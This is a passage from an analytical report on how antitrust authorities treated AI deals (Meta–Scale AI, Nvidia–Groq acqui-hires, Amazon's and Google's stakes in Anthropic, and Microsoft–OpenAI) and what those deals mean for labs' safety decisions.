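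Within days of the deal, and without evidence of a leak, Scale's largest customer, Google, was reportedly cutting its ties, and Microsoft and xAI were reconsidering theirs, according to *Meta’s $14.3 Billion Stake in Scale AI Sparks Client Exodus* (Chawla, 2025). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would continue to work with Scale because it wanted a range of suppliers, according to *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI then confirmed that it was winding the work down, but said it had started doing so before the deal. In July Scale cut about 200 jobs, 14% of its staff, and blamed its own overly rapid expansion. The customer departures therefore can't all be attributed to Meta's investment, although the timing of Google's is hard to explain otherwise.

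Meta's rivals left Scale by choice rather than being shut out, which is almost the reverse of foreclosure. Meta bore part of the cost because it owned 49% of a business that was losing its best customers. Other labelling companies gained the work. An authority that looked only at labelling might reasonably have found little harm to competition.

Model testing is more sensitive than data labelling. A company that tests a model's safeguards learns which prompts defeat them, and a lab will hesitate to share that knowledge with a supplier that a rival half owns. Published rankings also depend on readers trusting the tester to be impartial. A lab that distrusts Scale's labelling can buy elsewhere, but people who relied on Scale's rankings may not be able to tell whether they are still fair.

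Scale continued its safety research after the deal. In November 2025, its researchers published PropensityBench, which tests whether models choose dangerous tools when under pressure to finish a task. But Summer Yue, who had led research at Scale, moved to Meta to direct its alignment work, so some of the expertise that had served the whole industry now serves one company. Nobody appears to have shown that Scale has favoured Meta's models in its tests. So far the deal has mainly damaged Scale's position as a neutral supplier, which may have happened without Meta misusing anything.

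### The FTC's response and Nvidia's deal with Groq

FTC officials took a tougher line on acqui-hires in 2026. In January the chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that the FTC is asking whether companies should have reported these deals, and whether some of the deals broke the rule against structuring a deal to avoid reporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reported that another commissioner, Mark Meador, warned companies against using "creative deal structures" for that purpose. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites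 Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

That same month the FTC and DOJ asked the public how to improve their merger notification rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) reports an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor. The agencies say some of these deals combine a licence with an acqui-hire and leave the start-up "intact but not competitively viable". Character.AI fits that description fairly well. The request proposes no remedy for such a start-up's users and does not mention AI safety.

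The agencies are considering whether to extend the filing rules to acqui-hires and some non-exclusive licences. At present they generally treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, which may require a filing, but they do not treat a non-exclusive licence that way. This helps explain why Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all chose non-exclusive licences. But companies often sign ordinary software licences and hire each other's engineers, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that a loosely worded rule could lead to a large number of filings about routine business.

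New rules are also some way off. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas threw out the FTC's expanded notification form because the agency had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs. According to A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster*, the judge noted that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The firm reports that the FTC expects to propose new rules by the end of 2026, and thinks a final version would probably take effect in early to mid-2028. This time the FTC could point to specific AI deals, but it would need evidence that they did harm.

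Meanwhile, the DOJ is testing how far the existing rules reach, mainly by investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference (running trained models). In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology non-exclusively and to hire several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. Any effect on safety is indirect, because Groq's main product was hardware and the deal did not separate a chatbot from its developers.

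The DOJ opened its investigation soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, Reuters reports, citing the New York Times. The DOJ is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia answered that the Groq story shows "the American system working as designed".

The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* predicts that the case will be hard to prove. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, so Nvidia can deny that it took control. But Groq has lost its founder and senior engineers and has been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild. Nvidia has also made a similar deal with Poolside, an AI lab, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 staff. The repetition makes it somewhat harder to defend each deal as a one-off commercial decision.

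The Next Web also suggests that deals like this may not count as mergers in the EU. That seems too pessimistic, given the European Commission's view of the Inflection deal. The turnover thresholds are probably the larger gap in Europe.

As of early December 2026, neither US agency appears to have brought a case over an AI acqui-hire.

### Why an acqui-hire is hard to undo

When an authority wins a case against an ordinary merger, it can make the buyer sell what it bought. In an acqui-hire, the most valuable thing the buyer gets is people, and a court will not order them back to a former employer. Kazimirov argues that courts should not restrict employees' mobility in any case, and sees this protection from divestiture as the whole point of structuring a deal this way. The buyer may not be able to keep the people either, and Shazeer has since left Google for OpenAI.

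An authority could change the licence instead, for example by cancelling it or by making the buyer share any improvements with the start-up. That might help a company like Groq, which has chip designs to license, but it would have done little to help Character.AI, which had lost the engineers who could keep its models up to date.

Fines are easier to impose, but they are small in relation to these deals. In 2025 the maximum fine for failing to report a US merger was about $53,000 a day. If Nvidia was required to report the Groq deal and failed to do so for a full year, it would owe at most about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of the lower reported price. A company might willingly pay that to avoid review. A finding that the company broke the law might matter more than the fine, because other companies could no longer assume that the deal structure is legally safe.

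The agencies' anti-avoidance rule lets them disregard a deal's form if the parties chose it to avoid notification. The agencies have rarely invoked the rule, according to A&O Shearman, perhaps because it is hard to apply without leaving companies unsure what is allowed. They would also have to prove that the parties meant to avoid notification, and start-ups can often give other reasons for a licence, such as needing cash.

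Kazimirov proposes that for each start-up a large company absorbs in this way, it should have to give up a proportionate amount of control over other AI developers it relies on, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This would give the company a reason to hesitate without affecting any employee. But an authority would need a legal basis for interfering in a separate partnership, and the company would be unlikely to give up control voluntarily. Kazimirov also suggests a milder option, in which founders and staff informally promise to leave together or not at all, unless the start-up has a viable plan without those who go. This could protect the people left behind at a company like Character.AI, but the promise would not be binding.

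Notification before the deal closes looks more promising than any of these. The employees could still resign, but the authority could hold up the licence and the payment to investors that make it attractive for a whole team to leave at once. If it found a competition problem, it could let the deal proceed on condition that the start-up kept enough money and staff to remain a serious competitor. In a case like Character.AI's, that condition would have left more people to look after the product and more money for anyone it harmed, although the company could still have spent nothing on safety.

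## Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as a lab founded for AI safety. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) estimates that the two companies have put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic. Both also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Unlike Inflection and Character.AI, Anthropic kept its staff, so these deals would affect safety mainly by giving the investors a say in its decisions, or by leaving it with bills it could pay only by growing fast. The CMA reviewed both deals in 2024, and the DOJ asked a US court to make Google sell its shares.

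### What each investor had in 2024

The table draws on three CMA documents: *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the *Summary of phase 1 decision* in the same case, and *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $4 billion: $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 | Redacted (press reports put the total at about $2.55 billion) |
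| Shares | Loans that could convert into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares, plus loans that could convert into more |
| Computing power | Anthropic's main cloud provider, but not its only one; Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's own chips | Not exclusive; includes Google's own chips and others, such as Nvidia's |
| Selling the models | Through Amazon's marketplace, Bedrock, with a licence to use them in Amazon's own services | Through Google's marketplace, Vertex AI |
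| Say in decisions | A right to consult, advise and address management on significant business issues | The same |
| Other rights | Notice of any possible change of control, with time to make a counteroffer | Two further rights, both redacted |

The consultation rights let each investor give its views but not veto decisions. Amazon's right to make a counteroffer could matter more in the long run. Potential buyers would know that Amazon would learn of any bid for Anthropic and could make its own, which might deter some of them and would make Amazon more likely to end up owning the company.

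Google's rights came from a private side letter that Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. The CMA learned of the letter only on 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. By then, Google had held the right to advise Anthropic, a leading AI lab, for a year and a half. Such delays can easily happen when companies don't have to report their deals.

### Why the two reviews ended differently

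Both deals fell outside UK merger law, but for different reasons.

On 27 September 2024, the CMA decided the Amazon case on the grounds that the deal met neither of its size tests. Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. The CMA also looked for a product or service of which Amazon and Anthropic together supplied at least 25% in the UK. It tried several descriptions and measures and asked other companies for data, but found none that met the threshold. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon denied. The CMA said only that rights and contracts like Amazon's could contribute to such influence in some circumstances.

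The size question was harder in Google's case, because Google and Anthropic both offered a leading foundation model and had a chatbot. Anthropic still did not meet the turnover test, but the CMA left open whether the two companies met the share test. It decided the case on control, concluding on 19 November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director, and none of the contracts required its consent to a course of action. Its consultation rights could have helped it influence Anthropic's commercial policy, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Google's expertise might have led other shareholders to follow its advice, but Amazon had plenty of expertise too. Anthropic got computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels, and kept raising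 money from a range of investors, seemingly to avoid depending on one company. The CMA also read many internal documents, which showed frequent contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters.

Several of these reasons depend on Amazon. Google seemed to have less influence over Anthropic because Anthropic had another large investor with similar rights, similar expertise and a bigger role as a supplier. But the CMA never decided how much influence Amazon had, because it had closed that case two months earlier when the deal fell short of the size thresholds for review. Amazon's influence was therefore reviewed less thoroughly than Google's, even though Amazon supplied most of Anthropic's computing power.

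After the CMA's decision on its partnership with Google, Anthropic told The Herald that it was an independent company. The CMA had concluded only that it lacked jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form".

### What the decisions say about the trust and safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic designed this structure to keep the company to its mission even when investors might prefer otherwise.

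The Amazon decision does not mention the trust. The Google decision describes it in a footnote and discusses it in one sentence, which records Anthropic's statement that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google. The CMA presumably asked about this because a trustee with ties to Google could have given Google indirect influence over the board. Redacted passages follow that sentence, and the published text does not discuss whether the trust could protect a safety decision from commercial pressure.

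Each decision uses the word "safety" twice, both times to describe Anthropic's business. Neither considers whether the partnership might change Anthropic's safety work. The CMA had little reason to consider this, because it did not get as far as assessing harm in either case. Its case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), shows that it invited comments on public-interest issues as well as competition, as in the Inflection case, so someone could have raised the effect on safety work.

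The Google decision is still useful evidence about safety because material influence concerns a company's strategic direction, which would include when it releases a model. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor. A lab that released a model early because Google's cloud customers were waiting for it would be a good example of such influence. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy.

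This is probably the best public evidence that an investor was not steering Anthropic, since the CMA could compel the companies to hand over documents. But it covers only one investor and ends in 2024. Officials reading the documents for evidence about commercial policy might also have overlooked a shortened safety test.

### The proposal to make Google sell its stake

The DOJ sought to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of a case about web search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. The DOJ and a group of states worried that Google would extend its dominance to AI, and in November 2024 their proposed remedies included requiring Google to sell its interest in any company that controls an "AI Product", which covered Anthropic.

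Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). It asked to take part in the hearing on remedies and argued that the sale would cause several harms:

- A forced, rushed sale could depress Anthropic's market value and make it harder to raise money, as quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*.
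- With less money, Anthropic would struggle to develop new products and keep up in what it called "the tight race at the AI frontier".
- Its much larger rivals would gain market power, which was the very injury the DOJ wanted to prevent, according to Mintz (2025). VOA reports that Anthropic named OpenAI and Microsoft as the companies that would benefit.

All of these are harms to Anthropic's business or to competition. None of the passages these outlets quote mentions safety, although Anthropic may have raised it elsewhere in its filing. It would have been natural for the company to argue that if safety-minded labs need to be at the frontier, weakening one of them makes AI more dangerous. A judge designing a remedy also has more freedom to consider wider consequences than one deciding whether a merger is lawful. But Anthropic's lawyers had a good reason to concentrate on competition. The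 DOJ had to show that its remedy would restore competition, and arguing that the remedy would damage competition challenged that claim directly.

The reference to a "tight race" is awkward for Anthropic, which worries about racing but was asking the court to help it stay in the race. Competition authorities see a close race between labs as a sign that the market works, while people who fear that labs will cut corners to stay ahead would see it as part of the danger.

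In its revised proposal of 7 March 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments and asked instead for advance notice of future ones. The department explained that new evidence pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences" for AI if Google could not invest in it, according to VOA. The phrase could include safety, but in context it more naturally means less investment and weaker competition.

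Anthropic also opposed the notice requirement, arguing that having to warn the DOJ would give Google a "significant disincentive" to invest in smaller AI companies, according to techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*. This objection seems weaker than the first. Notice would have delayed an investment and drawn attention to it, but the DOJ would still have needed legal grounds to stop it. Notice would also have prevented a repeat of the UK case, where the authority found out about Google's side letter by accident.

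The DOJ did not object to a written argument from Anthropic in the Google search case, but it opposed testimony from co-founder Tom Brown because the company had known since October 2024 that a forced split was possible (MediaPost, *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*). In April 2025 the judge refused Anthropic's request to provide input on the remedies (Perlman 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*).

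In the remedies ruling of 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, rejected a plan that might later have forced it to sell the Android operating system, and ordered changes to its conduct, including an end to exclusive contracts (Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025)). The DOJ had withdrawn its demand about AI stakes, so the judge did not have to decide whether Google should give up its shares in Anthropic. AI still shaped the outcome. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. The 226-page ruling mentions OpenAI 30 times and Anthropic six times.

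It is hard to know whether a forced sale would have hurt Anthropic as much as the company predicted. Google had already paid for its shares, so selling them to another investor would not have taken money out of the lab. Any damage would have come later, if a low sale price had frightened other investors or if Google had become less willing to supply chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. Most of that came from investors other than Google, so Anthropic could perhaps have coped without Google. But Google's continued presence as a shareholder may have encouraged some of the others to invest.

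### The stakes and contracts by December 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg gives the investors' positions at that point:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic, all non-voting | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion, including $10 billion alongside the listing |
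| Value of the shares | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on the investor's cloud | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Amazon also holds loans that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. It can convert them only while its stake is 12% or less, and it chose not to waive this cap for the listing.

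Microsoft has become a third large partner. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic owes all three companies the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Microsoft also bought shares alongside the listing, as did the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

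Other commitments are as large. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The website The State of AI reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029.

The chip maker Broadcom lends Anthropic money to rent its chips. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of rent by issuing notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $10 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $10.9 billion a year later.

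Anthropic has also changed who controls it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, the trust may now choose a majority of the directors. The seven founders, through a company they own, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If Amazon or Google sells its shares to an unconnected buyer, those shares generally gain votes. A forced sale today would therefore create new voting shareholders, although the founders could still outvote them.

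In the same process, Anthropic described its conflicts of interest more bluntly than any authority has. It told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that these companies might put their own computing needs first, or those of rival labs they have invested in, and might use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it. These were also the main concerns FTC staff raised in January 2025. Lina Khan, who started the FTC study, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

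No competition authority appears to have acted on Amazon's or Google's stakes in Anthropic. The FTC opened an investigation in September 2026 into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI (Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026)), but it does not concern who owns the labs. In the US, purchases of non-voting shares are generally exempt from merger reporting, as Meta's investment in Scale AI was.

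### Whether the UK could review the deals now

Anthropic has almost certainly outgrown the size tests that it did not meet in 2024. The turnover threshold is now £100 million, and Anthropic had worldwide revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz. If just 1% of that came from UK customers, its UK turnover for the quarter was about £133 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024. The only doubt is about timing, because the CMA uses the last financial year and Anthropic was much smaller in 2025.

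The hybrid test introduced in January 2025 makes this less important. Google easily has the required 33% share in web search, and Amazon probably has it in online retail or cloud services. Anthropic's UK customers give it the necessary link to the UK. If this test had existed in September 2024, the CMA might well have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

The CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal becomes public, so it can no longer review the investments of 2023 and 2024. Google's $10 billion purchase in November 2026 is recent enough, but the outcome of a new review would depend on whether the CMA found that Google had gained material influence through it.

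The evidence on shareholding and the board favours the companies even more than it did in 2024. The investors still have no votes, the founders have a majority, and the trust can appoint most of the directors.

The evidence on supply is less clear. Anthropic has more suppliers than it had in 2024, but it has promised Amazon and Google far more money and relies on cloud companies' marketplaces to reach its customers. These marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it must have fallen in the third quarter.

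Funding could also give Google influence. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Under the CMA's guidance, an investor may gain influence if it can threaten to withdraw finance unless a company follows a particular policy. A contractual target is less flexible than a threat, and Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before it listed, so it could probably do without the money. The CMA would probably now have to examine the substance of both deals, and could still reach the conclusion it reached about Google in 2024.

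### Independence through several partners

Computing power is so expensive that Anthropic could hardly have stayed at the frontier without very large investors. It raised their money without giving them voting rights, and having several of them gives it bargaining power. If Amazon demanded an early release in return for more chips, Anthropic could threaten to move work to Google or Microsoft. Inflection had no comparable bargaining power by the time Microsoft hired its team, and OpenAI depended on one cloud company for years.

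Having several partners does little to protect Anthropic if they all want the same thing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each keep a fee when their customers use Claude, and each loses revenue if Anthropic holds back a model. They also profit as shareholders when Anthropic grows. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on its holdings in private companies. Most of that came from Anthropic, and a long pause in releases might reverse some of it.

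Google's interests are more mixed because it sells its own Gemini models to many of the same customers. Suppose a delay costs Anthropic $1 billion in profit, and half of that goes to Google through Gemini. Google gains $500 million but loses some cloud fees and the equivalent of about $134 million through its 13.4% stake, so it might still gain overall. Google would then have little reason to hurry Anthropic, but it might be tempted to hold back chips when Anthropic needed them most, perhaps for safety research as well as for new products.

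### The cost of slowing down

PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced models a few weeks before the company filed to go public. These contracts partly determine whether Anthropic could afford to slow down.

Anthropic could clearly afford a short pause in releases. Its minimum payments to Amazon and Google, spread evenly, come to about $2.3 billion a month. If it released nothing new for six months, it would owe them about $14 billion, roughly a tenth of the cash it had before listing. It would still earn money from its existing models, and it could use the computing power for safety research.

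A pause of several years would be much harder. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash before the listing. The company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing, which probably requires better models. Its commitment to Amazon averaged $800 million a year in 2023 and now averages $11 billion a year.

If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would also help its competitors. Google and Amazon would collect the minimum payments even if Anthropic left the machines idle, and could spend the money on their own models. An agreement that slowed all the labs would remove much of this problem, which may be one reason Anthropic prefers one. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will do the rest of what it proposes only if the whole industry does.

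The cloud contracts are probably not the main obstacle to a pause. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A lab with that plan would feel pressure to hurry even if it owed its suppliers nothing. The founders chose the plan and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust, so the trust may be unable to insist on a pause they oppose.

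Google's revenue targets for Anthropic are the most direct link between an investor's money and the pace of Anthropic's work. If a delayed model made Anthropic miss a target, the company could lose part of the $30 billion. Anthropic redacted the targets from the published contracts, so outsiders cannot work out how long a delay would make it miss one. The CMA or the FTC could demand the full text, but neither appears to have done so.

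## Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft became the largest investor, putting in more than $13 billion by early 2025. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the subsidiary, which on paper gave OpenAI unusually strong protection against commercial pressure, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Competition authorities examined how much control Microsoft had gained over OpenAI. Only the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who later reviewed how much control the nonprofit would keep, obtained terms on safety.

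### The three levels of control

UK merger law recognises two levels of control above material influence. An investor with de facto control can determine a company's policy, not just affect it, even without a majority of the votes. The highest level is legal control, through a controlling interest. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger, but even a large gain in influence within a level does not. The CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control.

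The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in July 2019. It cited the size of Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing power and the companies' close working ties. Microsoft agreed, although OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no such influence.

Microsoft lost little by agreeing, because the four-month limit for reviewing influence it had held since 2019 had long passed. The CMA would have jurisdiction only if Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

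The CMA had passed up two earlier chances to investigate. In 2019 it saw no reason to, because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about a further investment of $10 billion. The CMA decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new contracts did not change this. ChatGPT made OpenAI important only after the CMA's deadline to act had passed.

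Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, faced much the same problem. It decided its case in September 2023 and published a summary on 15 November (Bundeskartellamt, 2023). *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* explains that Microsoft gained "material competitive influence" in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. That was enough for a merger under German law, but OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany until 2023. By then the authority could act only if the link had strengthened in a way that mattered for competition, and it found no such change. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive two days after the summary was published.

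The EU has a stricter threshold for merger review than Germany because its law requires one company to gain control of another. In April 2024 the European Commission decided not to open a formal merger investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction, according to unnamed sources cited in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024).

### The CMA's inquiry

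The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023, 17 days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, got his job back with Microsoft's help. It suspected that Microsoft's involvement might show that its influence over OpenAI had increased to de facto control. If so, Microsoft might be able to keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and software makers. The two companies also competed directly in areas such as chatbots. The CMA took 15 months to decide, nearly all of it before the formal inquiry began. It launched that inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

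The evidence pointed both ways.

| | Signs of Microsoft's influence | Signs of OpenAI's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and governance | Largest investor; regular contact with senior managers; considerable influence over commercial policy | No right to appoint a director; new money from other investors in 2024; a larger board with mostly independent directors |
| Computing power | Exclusive supplier for years, while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly | More freedom to use other suppliers from January 2025 |
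| Technology and sales | Exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property; a planned project with a competitor of Microsoft's did not go ahead | A deal with Apple; ChatGPT features for Google Drive; a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers |

Computing power seems to have been the most important of the three. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The details are redacted, but the published text says that the arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. OpenAI also changed its account in September 2024, when it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", which the CMA has not named, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position.

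On 21 January 2025 the companies announced new terms. Microsoft would have a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, and OpenAI could use other providers for whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The new terms allowed OpenAI to form Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API.

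Six weeks later the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not de facto control. It gave particular weight to the new terms, so it might have found the case harder in December. *Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that some of the changes to the partnership may have been a response to the investigation. If so, the CMA helped to loosen Microsoft's hold on OpenAI without establishing that it had jurisdiction. This could help or harm safety. Like Anthropic, OpenAI could now play suppliers off against each other, but it could also get more computing power and build stronger models sooner.

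The CMA's published decision mentions safety once, when it reports OpenAI's statement that it alone decides how to divide resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. The CMA accepted that OpenAI chooses which models to develop. It did not discuss whether pressure from Microsoft affected safety work, and it did not need to do so to answer its question about control. It also stressed that it had not ruled out competition concerns.

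### The board crisis of November 2023

In early November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft had no representative on the board. It had once had the right to appoint a director but never used it, and the 2023 contracts dropped that right.

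On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft got less than an hour's notice. On the evening of 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On the morning of 21 November, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return, that Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it.

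After reading internal documents from both companies, the CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them. The dismissal had nothing to do with the partnership, and Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors afterwards. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. Microsoft had a say in the new board through Altman, but not a decisive one. Even so, the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

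For safety, the most worrying feature of the crisis is that the board had all the legal power it needed and still backed down. No court or shareholder overruled it. It gave in because the staff threatened to leave, and without them it would have had little left to govern. Microsoft made that threat believable because it could offer the staff jobs, computing power and a licence to the technology they had been working on.

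The crisis is weaker evidence about how a partner would react to a safety decision. The directors were not trying to stop a particular model, and they gave the staff and the public only a brief explanation. The staff may have been loyal to Altman, angry at the board or afraid for the value of their shares, and any of these could have produced a revolt without Microsoft. A board that halted a release and published alarming test results might keep much more support. But it would also threaten Microsoft's revenue, giving Microsoft a stronger reason to intervene.

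The CMA's test was also a poor guide to this risk, because the CMA examined whether Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy in general. A partner without that power may still be able to make a single decision unworkable, such as a board's decision to stop a dangerous release.

Merger law could not have helped the board in time either. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the move would have resembled the Inflection deal on a much larger scale, and the CMA would probably have treated it as a merger. But even a phase 1 review takes weeks, and the board backed down in four days.

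### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had allegedly bypassed the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the tests. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms.

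The test was small, and nobody appears to have shown that it hurt anyone, so it matters more as evidence of how the safeguard worked. A joint board can review only what the partners bring to it, and a partner with a model on its own servers can easily use it without asking. Keach Hagey later reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse by chance from an employee, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. If that is right, the failure was partly OpenAI's, because its managers did not tell the directors what they needed to know to supervise the partnership.

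The CMA did not mention the Deployment Safety Board in its published decision. The India test could have been relevant evidence of who decided when and where OpenAI's models reached the public, although one small test would hardly have proved control.

### The observer seat

After the crisis, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while the CMA was investigating the partnership and the FTC was studying it. Microsoft said the new board had made good progress and the observer role was no longer needed. OpenAI promised regular meetings with its partners and investors instead, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security. The CMA later counted the loss of the seat as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits.

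OpenAI probably lost some oversight, but not much, when Microsoft gave up its board observer seat. An observer hears what the directors hear, which can be more than the company chooses to tell guests at a meeting. Microsoft also had reason to pay attention, since a serious accident with an OpenAI model would have damaged its own products. But its observer could not block decisions, held the position for seven months at most, and represented a company that earned money from releases. Microsoft also stayed in regular contact with OpenAI's managers.

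If antitrust pressure did lead Microsoft to leave, competition and safety concerns conflicted in this case. A competition authority sees access to a lab's board as a possible source of influence. Someone worried about safety might want more outsiders at board meetings, provided they had no stake in a quick release.

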